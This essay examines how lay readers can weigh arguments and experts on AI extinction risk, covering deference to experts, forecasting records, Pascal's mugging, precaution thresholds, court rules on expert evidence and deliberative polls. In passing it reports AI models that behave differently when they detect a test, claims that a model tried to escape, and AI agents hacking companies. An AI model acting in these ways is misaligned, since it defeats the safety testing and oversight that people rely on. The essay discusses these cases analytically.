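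Staff have a more one-sided interest, because many own shares that gain value if their company grows, and criticising it publicly may lose them both their job and their colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose valuable shares. OpenAI later said that it would not take them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Their choices are good evidence that they meant what they said, but sincere people can be wrong. People who already fear AI are also more likely to resign over it, so a series of such resignations doesn't show what the typical employee thinks.

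Outside critics have interests too. Soares has a book to sell and runs an institute whose donors support it because they take extinction seriously. Campaign groups would struggle to raise money if the danger went away. On the other side, LeCun spent years at Meta while it invested billions in AI, and investors who call the fears hysterical may own stakes in the companies that regulation would restrain. Academics who have said for years that the danger is real, or that it is fantasy, would be embarrassed to change their minds.

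A source's interests are more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding whom to trust, because a reader who ruled out everyone with an interest could end up trusting nobody. If a company says that its model passed a safety test, the reader can look for a tester whom the company does not pay. If a campaign group says that a model tried to escape, the reader can find the original report and see what the researchers had set up. The reader has no similar way to check the claim that a future system will seize power.

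### Whose forecasts have held up?

A critic can make either side look foolish by picking one failed prediction. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but hospitals are still training them. In 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots were soon correctly answering questions about situations like this.

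A fair track record includes every forecast a person made, on questions chosen before the outcomes were known. The closest thing to this is the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. Since 2022, people who expected fast progress have generally predicted its speed better than people who expected slow progress.

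Several forecasters moved further in that direction in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" reported that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. In "AI 2027" such systems arrive in 2027, but before this update even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that they would arrive before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's "'I was seriously wrong'" (November 2026).

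In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. But in a debate Patel also published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for AI that can do all human work.

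These revisions count against the forecasters' earlier, slower estimates, but the new forecasts can't be counted as successes until their dates arrive. If 2027 ends without AI that can replace the best researchers, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been too early, as its critics expected. Erdil's forecast of 2040 will take much longer to test.

The three revisions are only partly independent. Forecasters read the same news and often read each other, so when one shortens a forecast, others can be expected to do the same. But they didn't all rely on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, while Patel was impressed by AI's results in mathematics.

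### From capabilities to danger

Suppose the AI Futures Project turns out to be right about 2027. How much more should we then believe its authors about extinction?

A non-expert's choice of expert probably deserves only a little more trust than their judgement of the arguments. Amodei's optimistic essay suggested that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and "AI 2027" also predicted it within a few years. Since both predicted rapid progress, that progress can't show which of them is right about what comes next.

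A forecaster's good record of predicting AI capabilities supports the claim that people will build highly capable AI, but not the other steps in the argument for alarm. The record might show good judgement in general, which would be some reason to listen to the forecaster on those steps too. But in the tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

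AI progress means that anyone who felt safe because powerful AI was 50 years away needs a new reason to feel safe. The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A reader who adopts those figures and thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely would estimate the risk at 6%. Becoming 90% sure that progress will be rapid would raise that estimate to about 9%, and complete certainty would raise it only to 10%. To go higher, the reader would need evidence about what rapid progress leads to.

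A record of forecasting smaller harms would be more relevant. Someone who in 2025 had predicted roughly how often AI agents would break into companies in 2026 would have shown some understanding of how AI goes wrong and how well people contain it. But even that record would include only accidents that people survived.

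## Should you believe an argument because you cannot refute it?

If you accept an argument's premises and can't find a mistake in its reasoning, it seems that you ought to accept its conclusion. But consider this proof that 2 equals 1. Take two equal numbers, a and b, multiply both sides of a = b by a, and subtract b² from both sides:

a² − b² = ab − b²

Both sides factorise:

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

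Cancelling (a − b) leaves a + b = b. Since a equals b, this means that 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

A schoolchild may find nothing wrong with any of these steps and still be right to reject the conclusion. (The mistake is cancelling a − b, which means dividing by zero.) We can't consistently deny the conclusion while accepting the premises and every step, but we can decide that there must be a mistake somewhere, even if we can't say where.

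You can reject a proof that 2 = 1 without finding the error, because you already know the conclusion is false. But nobody can rule out "AI will kill everyone" or "people will stay in control" that way, so someone who can't refute an argument for either claim has to decide how much that failure should count in the claim's favour.

### Rival histories

Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes how he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, and found it so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read the rebuttals, he couldn't believe he had been so dumb. Then the replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds.

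Reading other crackpots changed Alexander's mind. They explained Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be right. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness".

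Alexander's reasoning follows from how poorly he can tell true theories from false ones. At least three of those four theories are false. If false theories convinced him only half the time, all three would have convinced him just one time in eight, so his rate was probably higher. At a rate of 80%, even if true theories always convinced him, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, and being convinced should raise a theory's chance of being true from 1% to only about 1.2%. Alexander treats the ratio as 1, which means that being convinced is no evidence. He also says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person was right. That goes too far, because a ratio of 1 leaves a 1% credence at 1%.

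Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks most people are right to reject anything that sounds weird, since a clever talker could otherwise argue them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have confirmed them. But somebody has to take strange ideas seriously, or nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong.

He evidently doesn't feel helpless about AI, since he co-wrote "AI 2027" and puts the chance of extinction at one in five or higher. This is consistent if he can judge arguments about AI better than he could judge arguments about Noah's flood, but his readers may not be able to.

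### Leaving it to the experts

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives educated people similar advice. In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, he writes that an ordinary person facing a public controversy can adopt the view of most experts, assess the evidence personally, or give up on finding the answer. Huemer thinks assessing the evidence is usually the worst choice, although teachers usually recommend it.

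If the experts agree, someone who studies the question will either reach the same view and gain nothing, or reach a different one and probably be wrong. A newcomer is also unlikely to settle a question on which the experts disagree, since clever people have already spent years on it.

Huemer asks professors to imagine a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied a hard problem in moral philosophy and reached a conclusion. Hardly any professor would adopt that conclusion on the student's word. If the student's method isn't reliable enough for the professor to trust the conclusion, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

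He also compares experts and lay people to two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would choose the better device, but using both gives more information. If their errors are independent and "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, two "yes" readings raise the probability of "yes" to 86%. If the better device reads "yes" and the worse one "no", the probability is 73%. The worse device never reverses the better one's verdict, but its reading should affect how confident we are.

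Huemer accepts that an ideal reasoner would gain from the extra information, but he thinks real people would give their own impression too much weight. In this example, someone who trusted both devices equally would end up at 50% instead of 73%. Grundmann goes further in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, arguing that we should typically defer to experts without using any of our own reasons about the subject.

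Huemer's advice implies that lay readers should suspend judgement about extinction from AI, because informed people disagree widely about it. He makes an exception when bias has kept the experts from thinking carefully, and both sides of the AI dispute say that about their opponents. But to rely on this exception, lay readers need evidence that the experts are biased and also some reason to think that they themselves are less biased.

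### Robes and beads

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used Alexander's essay to argue against fears about AI. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), he says he used to listen to a radio show about UFOs while driving home through the Vermont woods, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Scenarios about AI gave him the same feeling.

He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, they have made an ironclad case. Judging that case on its merits is the "inside view". Someone taking the "outside view" ignores the content and considers that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

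Cegłowski thinks AI risk fails both tests. On the merits, he argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee power over others, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. From the outside, he thinks it looks like a religion, with an all-powerful being, a promise of immortality, constant urgency and a need for money. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of the time.

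Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated that last objection in June, but the objection is weaker than it used to be, because researchers now test real models for abilities such as strategic deception. They still can't test whether a future system would seize power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is now president, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which points out that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. On the outside view, it accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person, but argues that this matters much less once we have heard the person's arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI adds that a good objection should work better against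 false claims than against true ones, whereas a clown is just as easy to mock for saying 2 + 2 = 4 as for saying 2 + 2 = 5.

How far a listener can rely on the arguments instead of the outward signs depends on how well the listener can judge arguments. Suppose one in 10,000 such doorstep prophecies is true, and a listener is convinced by 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. A listener who is convinced should then put the chance that the prophecy is true at about one in 2,500. An astronomer who could check the visitors' observations might learn far more from the same conversation.

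The signs are also weaker evidence about AI than about the UFO. Urgency, high stakes and requests for money are common in cults, but also in real emergencies. Cegłowski opens his talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls this a legitimate concern, though it sounds mad from the outside, and the physicists settled it by calculation. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AI. The comparison with religion also counts against optimists, since friendly AI is supposed to make people immortal.

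### One voice among many

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that your own conviction should count no more than that of one other person equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's reasons. A stranger who knew only this should say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam stayed above 60% because of the shape of the leaves, he would be counting that evidence twice, since his 80% already takes it into account.

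Larger groups do better still if their members' errors are independent. The average of 100 guesses at the number of sweets in a jar will typically be about ten times closer to the true number than a single guess. On most subjects there are also people who know much more than we do. Lewis therefore advises us to believe the experts when they agree, and to have little confidence in any answer when they don't.

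When informed people disagree about a question, a simple argument they all know is unlikely to settle it. A beginner in economics may think it obvious that a minimum wage destroys jobs, then learn that a panel of 38 economists was fairly evenly split. The economists all know the beginner's argument, so they presumably know something else as well. Similarly, "just switch it off" probably doesn't refute the case for alarm about AI, and "power helps with almost any goal" probably doesn't prove it, because informed people who reject each argument have already heard it.

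This reasoning applies less well to AI than to economics, because 63% of the machine-learning researchers and others in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Some of them may disagree with the argument because they have never examined it.

### When the experts are wrong or divided

In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky objects to trusting experts whether or not they deserve it. He would rather judge each field separately, by its results and by whether its members gain anything from being right. When a girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour, he feared brain damage, but it was an ordinary migraine. A dermatologist's cream failed to cure his dandruff, and years later he got rid of it with an antifungal shampoo he found online. He concludes that he should check what doctors tell him and distrust himself too.

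Deference can also make a mistake last longer. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd whose members guessed a cow's weight one at a time, each mixing their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more people deferred to the earlier guesses, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

Deference can preserve much of an early error. Suppose 100 people guess a weight in turn. The first is 100 kg out, and the other 99 all see the weight exactly. If nobody defers, the average guess is 1 kg out. If each later guess is 90% the average of the earlier guesses and 10% the person's own estimate, the final average is still about 66 kg out. Lewis accepts that modesty makes people slow to recognise new truths, including moral ones such as the horror of slavery, but replies that it protects them from a larger number of new mistakes.

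It is harder to decide whom to believe when experts disagree. Lewis asks what an outsider in the early 1940s should have thought about the chance of explosives vastly more powerful than any known. Explosives experts would probably have said there was none, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. To choose between them, the outsider had to know whether this was a question about explosives or about physics. Lewis suggests looking for a third group that had heard both, such as the American and German governments, which backed the physicists' view. Without such a group, he admits that modesty offers only "a counsel of despair".

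Yudkowsky is more hopeful. He says it is far easier to pick the right expert in an existing dispute than to become one, just as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race than to win it. His main example is siding with the economist Scott Sumner against the Bank of Japan, which he thought was costing the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. He wrote that Japan's economy had been shrinking, and that it grew by 2.3% after the bank changed course.

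Matthew Barnett found in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) that the official figures don't show this. The economy had not been shrinking, except during the global recession, and growth of about 2% in 2013 was not a clear break from the trend. Barnett doesn't think the bank was wrong to create more money, so Yudkowsky may have picked the right economist, but he was wrong about the evidence he had.

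### Two outsiders

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. They accepted it only in the 1960s, after new evidence from the ocean floor. Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, claimed in 1950 that Venus had been a comet that passed close to the Earth in ancient times. Astronomers rejected this and still do.

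| Approach | On Wegener in 1930 | On Velikovsky in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander: ignore arguments you judge badly | Wrong | Right |
| Huemer: believe what most experts believe | Wrong until the 1960s | Right |
| Cegłowski: distrust a case with bad outward signs | Probably wrong, since a weather scientist was overturning geology | Right |
| Lewis: follow the experts, with some allowance for dissent | Too sceptical, then corrected as geologists changed their minds | Right |
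| Yudkowsky: judge the field and the arguments | Perhaps right, though the missing force was a serious objection | Right only for someone who can tell good physics from bad |

Two cases chosen with hindsight can't show which approach is best. The answer depends partly on how many outsider theories are false, like Velikovsky's, for each one that is true, like Wegener's. If one outsider theory in 20 is true, someone who rejects them all will be right 19 times out of 20.

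Many AI researchers now also take the danger from AI seriously. Hinton and Bengio, who helped to found the field, have warned about it, and the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave extinction a 5% chance. A modest reader who adopts that figure will take the danger far more seriously than one who dismisses it as a cult belief.

### The mugger

A lay reader who wrongly rejected continental drift in 1930 lost nothing by it, but even a small chance that an argument is right seems to matter when its conclusion is that everyone may die.

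Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky named in 2007, shows where this can lead. A stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives. You think the chance that this is true is one in a trillion. The expected number of lives saved is then

10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000

which is far more than any charity could save for $10. If you lower the probability, the stranger can just promise more lives. Most false arguments have to convince you that they are probably true, but the mugger only has to convince you that the promise isn't quite impossible. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, and has never met anyone who lives by it either.

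There are good reasons to keep the money. A promise to save a thousand times as many people may be at least a thousand times less likely to be true, in which case raising the offer gains the mugger nothing. You can also imagine a stranger who would kill a quadrillion people if you paid, and you have no more reason to believe the mugger's promise than to believe that such a stranger exists.

Cegłowski calls enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities "the hallmark of AI alarmism". He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pictured the happiness of future beings as tears of joy that could refill the oceans every second. If trillions of future lives are at stake, almost any chance of saving them seems to matter more than fighting malaria or preventing war.

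But most people who fear AI don't think the probability is tiny. At the researchers' median of 5%, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people alive today is about 400 million. Even the 0.12% given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project would mean about ten million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

Many sceptics don't think the argument for alarm is a Pascal's mugging either. They think it fails at a particular step, as Thorstad does, or that safety measures will keep pace, as LeCun does. Someone who calls AI risk a Pascal's mugging still has to show that the probability is tiny, which is what the two sides disagree about.

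The charge fits some versions of the argument. A reader can test a version by leaving out all future generations and seeing whether the argument still holds. Optimists can argue the same way as the mugger, by claiming that even a tiny chance of losing a galaxy full of happy people makes any delay to AI unacceptable.

### Moving part of the way

An argument that we can't refute can make us less confident in our current view without making us accept the argument's conclusion. Lewis suggests a similar response when a dissenter with a fairly good record attacks a consensus. We should become less confident in the consensus without adopting the dissenter's view. For example, if a reader starts with a credence of 5% in a conclusion, and is 1.5 times as likely to be convinced by the argument if the conclusion is true as if it is false, being convinced should raise that credence to about 7%.

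Lewis also advises people who think they have found a decisive new point to estimate how much it would change experts' views, then tell the experts and see. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was a test of this kind, and neither the specialists nor the superforecasters persuaded the other group much. By Lewis's standard, both groups should have lowered their opinion of how strong their own arguments were.

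It also helps to keep separate numbers for your own impression and your overall credence. Adam can say that the tree looks to him 80% likely to be an oak, but that his overall credence is 60% because Beatrice disagrees. Suppose Beatrice has also moved to 60% and announces only that. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, then averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%. If Beatrice had announced her original 40%, he would have got 53%. Because her 60% already takes Adam's opinion into account, Charlie counts that opinion one and a half times.

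Lewis therefore recommends announcing your own impression but relying on the overall figure. In the example of the cow, this would bring the crowd's error back down to 1 kg. Lewis quotes a similar view from Sumner, the economist whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan. Sumner says that economists like him should argue for whatever they think is true, but should carry out the consensus policy if someone made them dictator. Not everyone can do this, and Lewis admits that people may need to be overconfident to spend years on an idea that will probably fail.

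When a researcher puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5%, it is often unclear whether the figure reflects only their own reading of the arguments or also takes other experts' views into account. They may have raised it because Hinton is worried, or lowered it because LeCun isn't. Anyone who averages such figures may therefore count Hinton's and LeCun's views many times.

Huemer would have lay readers suspend judgement when experts are this divided. A reader could do this by deciding that anything from 1% to 30% is reasonable and declining to pick a figure, while still rejecting claims that disaster is certain or impossible. Suspending judgement doesn't mean treating the risk as zero or settling on 50%, which would make a reader far more worried about extinction than the median researcher. A reader who can't refute an argument can consistently decline to believe it, as long as they don't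 conclude that it is false.

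## How should you decide when you cannot settle the argument?

A legislator can suspend judgement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe but must still vote on a bill or abstain, and either choice has consequences. Voting doesn't require a settled belief. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need to know whether the chance of rain is 60% or 90%, because either is high enough to justify taking one.

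The same reasoning works for a precaution against AI risk. Let p be the probability of the harm without the precaution, r the share of that risk the precaution would remove, L the loss if the harm happens, and C the cost of the precaution, in the same units as L. The precaution is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would remove 30% of the risk of a harm that costs 100. It is then worth taking if

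p > 1 / (0.3 × 100) ≈ 3.3%

| Reader's credence in the harm | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | No |
| 5% | 1.5 | Yes |
| 50% | 15 | Yes |

The readers at 5% and 50% should vote the same way, even though they disagree about AI much more than the readers at 1% and 5%, who should vote differently.

All three readers could agree on a cheaper precaution. If it costs 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.33%, so even the reader at 1% should support it. If it costs 20, the threshold rises to 67%, and none of them should. People who disagree about the danger may therefore agree that companies should report serious accidents, which is fairly cheap, but still disagree about halting all new models.

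To avoid the problem of Pascal's mugging, it makes sense to check first whether a precaution passes when L includes only people alive today.

### Does the precaution work?

Public arguments about AI are mostly about p, but r and C can matter more. If the precaution above removed only 3% of the risk, the threshold would be 33%, far higher than most AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk. If it removed none, no credence would be high enough to justify it. If it increased the risk, for example by driving the work to less careful companies, r would be negative, and the more a reader feared AI, the more reason they would have to oppose the precaution.

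Suppose a reader thinks p is between 4% and 12% and r is between 1% and 50%. With r at 30%, the precaution is worth its cost across the whole range for p. With p at 8%, the expected benefit ranges from 0.08 to 4, so the decision depends on r. This reader would do better to spend the next hour finding out whether the precaution works than reading another essay on whether AI is dangerous. The cost can matter just as much. If C is between 0.5 and 5, the threshold for p ranges from 1.7% to 17% with r at 30%.

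A reader who is unsure about p and r can use an average for each, but only if the two are unrelated. Safety tests, for instance, might work well on mildly dangerous systems and badly on systems clever enough to cheat. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

- The risk is 1%, and testing removes 50% of it.
- The risk is 9%, and testing removes 10% of it.

The tests' benefit is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so it averages 0.7, which is less than the 1 needed to justify them. Multiplying the average risk (5%) by the average share removed (30%) gives 1.5, which overstates the benefit.

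### Waiting for better evidence

Waiting can be better than acting on a guess. Suppose a reader at 5% knows that a study will come out in a year. There is a one in three chance that it will raise the reader's credence to 13%, and a two in three chance that it will lower it to 1%. (These average 5%, as they must. Someone who expects a study to make them more worried on average should be more worried already.)

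Here is what each choice is worth, with the same precaution as before:

| Choice | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|
| Act now, permanently | 0.50 |
| Wait, and act only if the news is bad | 0.97 |
| The same, but after a year the precaution removes only 20% of the risk | 0.53 |
| The same, but after a year it removes only 15% | 0.32 |
| Act now, and cancel if the news is good, having paid a fifth of the cost | 0.83 |

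Waiting for the study is best if nothing is lost in the meantime, but acting now is better if the precaution becomes much less effective after a year. A precaution that can be cancelled is a good choice in either case, because the reader gets most of the money back if the study is reassuring.

A study is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A reader who is 50% confident in an argument and expects the study to move them to 40% or 60% will support the precaution either way, so they gain nothing by waiting. Researchers may also never be able to test AI's most dangerous abilities safely under realistic conditions, so someone who waits for proof that an AI system can disempower humanity may not get it until a system does so.

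Some steps are much easier to undo than others. A company can restart training after a pause, but it can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, once people have downloaded them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards. The pause followed Florida's request in September that a judge bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. If the pause turns out to be unnecessary, OpenAI can end it, though it can't get back the lost months or any lead it has lost to rivals.

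### When caution does harm

"Better safe than sorry" is poor advice when it isn't clear which choice is safe. If Amodei is right that AI could prevent or cure most infectious diseases and cancers, delaying it would lead to more deaths.

Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cost 10 million lives, and count only the eight billion people alive today. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

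p × r > 10 million / 8 billion = 0.125%

A reader who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should then support the delay if it would remove at least 2.5% of that risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who put the risk at 0.12%, should oppose it even if it would remove all the risk.

Nobody knows whether a delay would lead to 10 million deaths, and it could also be useless if companies spend the year doing nothing about safety. The objection is a reason to include the harm done by delay in C, but it doesn't justify rejecting every precaution, since some, such as reporting accidents, hardly delay anything.

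### A reading routine

Most people who read an essay about AI don't have to act on it right away, so they can take their time. Some evidence supports most of the following steps, though nobody seems to have tested them together.

1. Write down your credence before you start. People's own reports that a text changed their minds are unreliable, as the contrast between Wilson's survey and the AI Impacts poll suggested. A written number won't make you a better judge, but it will show how far the essay moved you.
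2. Restate the argument in a few plain sentences. This exposes jargon that adds nothing. It may also make you too confident, as easy medical texts did with their readers.
3. Take out the story. Remove the invented names, dates and conversations, then judge the conclusion by counting imagined futures, since counting cases makes people less prone to the conjunction fallacy.
4. Find the premise that carries the weight. Suppose each premise is false in turn, and see which one does the most damage to the conclusion. Look for missing premises too, since most of the arguments that Koçak and colleagues studied had at least one.
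5. Read the best opponent you can find. In the debate experiments, hearing both sides made judges somewhat more accurate than hearing one.
6. Check one factual claim to the bottom, by following it back to the original evidence.
7. Wait before you act. Most of the effect of talking to a persuasive AI faded within months. Reread your plain version of the argument before you decide, in case you have forgotten the good reasons too.

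Someone might argue, for example, that every leading company tests its models before release, so the public is safe. A reader could spend hours confirming that the companies run tests, but the argument depends on an unstated premise, that the tests catch every serious danger. The strongest objection is probably that some models behave differently when they detect a test. The reader could then look up an experiment on this.

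### Checking one claim to the bottom

The sixth step can take an hour or several years. *Minimal-trust investigations* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes the long version, in which you stop relying on other people's judgement about a claim and study the case for and against it until you can keep up with experts on that narrow point.

Karnofsky's main example comes from the early years of GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded. Many people say that insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. Karnofsky read the main review of the trials in full, then many of the original studies, some of them old and hard to find. He also looked into whether nets handed out today work as well as the nets in those trials, since mosquitoes can become resistant to the insecticide and people may not use the nets. The usual case for nets held up fairly well, though with more doubts than before.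 Most charities GiveWell examined were left in much more doubt.

The work on nets took at least dozens of hours, so nobody can investigate everything they believe so thoroughly. Karnofsky estimates that 99% of his beliefs rest on trust. But investigating one small part of a subject can help you decide whom to trust on the rest, because you can look for writers who reason well about the part you know. Karnofsky warns that a newcomer may misunderstand even that part, so he looks for people who are thoughtful and open to criticism, and doesn't require them to agree with him.

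Careful investigators can still disagree. A commenter who studied a different malaria programme in similar depth was much less convinced by it than Karnofsky was by the nets, mainly because of greater suspicion of older research. On AI, the method also has the weakness of any track record, because an accurate description of a laboratory test is only slight evidence that someone is right about extinction.

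A short investigation can check whether someone really said what others claim they said. Karnofsky says this can take less than an hour. The groups that went to court in San Francisco in November 2026 quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint also includes the next part, "In the meantime, there will be great companies created", but cites a 2024 article. A reader could look for a recording of the 2015 event, which might show whether Altman was joking.

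The complaint also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That could include extinction, but also a dictatorship or a terrible war. Anyone who reports it as a 25% chance of extinction has changed the claim, and a reader can check this in minutes.

### Expert evidence in court

Judges have to decide cases even when experts disagree, and the rules about which experts they hear depend on the court. Swenson reports that the November groups filed their case in San Francisco Superior Court. That is a state court, so California's rules on expert evidence apply.

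In the leading California case on those rules, Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, sued the University of Southern California over a clinical trial and claimed lost profits. Its expert estimated those profits by comparing Sargon with the six largest companies in the industry. The trial judge refused to admit this evidence, and the California Supreme Court (2012) agreed. The court held that a judge should exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative, if it rests on the wrong kind of material, or if the material doesn't support the reasoning.

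But the judge must not pick the better of two experts. The court "does not resolve scientific controversies" at this stage, so two experts who disagree completely about AI could both testify.

An expert who has studied the records of an AI system breaking into a company should have little trouble under these rules. An expert who says there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone would have more. The companies' lawyers could argue, much as Thorstad does, that the gap between experiments on today's models and that conclusion is too great. The court also quoted an older warning about figures that convey "a delusive impression of exactness". California courts are more sceptical of claims for lost profits from new businesses than from established ones, because a new business has no past sales to extrapolate from. A forecast about AI systems that nobody has built has a similar weakness.

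The groups' lawyers could reply by citing another part of the same judgment, where the court warns judges not to exclude experts merely because they can't be certain. That passage is also about profits, so neither side can be sure how a judge would apply it to AI.

California also keeps a separate test for new scientific techniques, which must be generally accepted in the relevant field. This could matter if an expert relied on a new method of measuring how dangerous a model is. Federal courts instead apply Rule 702. Under the version in force since December 2023 (reproduced by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces), the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods.

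The wording of the claim could matter as much as the rules on experts. In a civil case, the side bringing the claim usually has to show that a disputed fact is more likely than not to be true. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can't say that catastrophe is more likely than not, even though 5% is enough to justify the precaution in the first table. But the same person could be quite sure that the systems pose a risk of catastrophe.

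The groups have chosen the second kind of claim. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint lists five practices it says are unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law:

- having AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or surpasses people in general
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

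The claim about hacking concerns past events, so a judge could rule on it without deciding whether AI might destroy humanity. However, the claim might justify only a narrow order against hacking, while the groups want the companies to stop developing and releasing new models. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November.

Another judge avoided the question earlier in the year. When Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in a federal court in California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Musk had accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit, so the jury didn't need to know how dangerous AI is. It heard about some of the dangers anyway, from Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's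 lawyers called as an expert at $5,000 an hour. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May, but its verdict isn't evidence about AI risk.

### Citizens' panels

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public about a question, bring them together to study it, and then repeat the survey. Participants read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other.

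The largest of these polls on AI took place over a weekend in October 2023, when 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Meta ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report these changes:

| Country | Thought AI has a positive impact | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot |
|---|---|---|
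| Brazil | 77.6% → 81.7% | 62.0% → 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% → 61.0% | 61.7% → 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% → 74.6% | 64.2% → 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% → 54.4% | 59.5% → 71.3% |

Participants became more favourable to AI, but also more likely to agree that chatbots copy biases from their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, 3.9 in Germany and 2.9 in Brazil. The claim about bias is well supported, so this is some evidence that people learned something true.

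It is harder to say what made them more favourable. Many people tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys and may have liked it. Meta makes chatbots, so the briefings could have favoured them, though outside advisers vetted the material. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining the discussions, which helps rule out news coverage as the cause. But only 39% of the people invited to the discussions finished, compared with 74% of the control group, so the participants may have been unusually interested in technology.

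We also don't know whether better arguments caused the changes of opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberation, offers some evidence that they did, because it links such changes to people taking up well-reasoned arguments. But this link is a correlation, and a well-reasoned argument can still have a false premise.

Later panels came closer to questions of safety. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were wary of using agents for medical or financial decisions but open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. In terms of the calculation above, they were judging whether a safeguard would remove enough of the risk, which they could do without agreeing on how large the risk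 was. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project, so it would be useful to see whether a panel run without them reached the same view.

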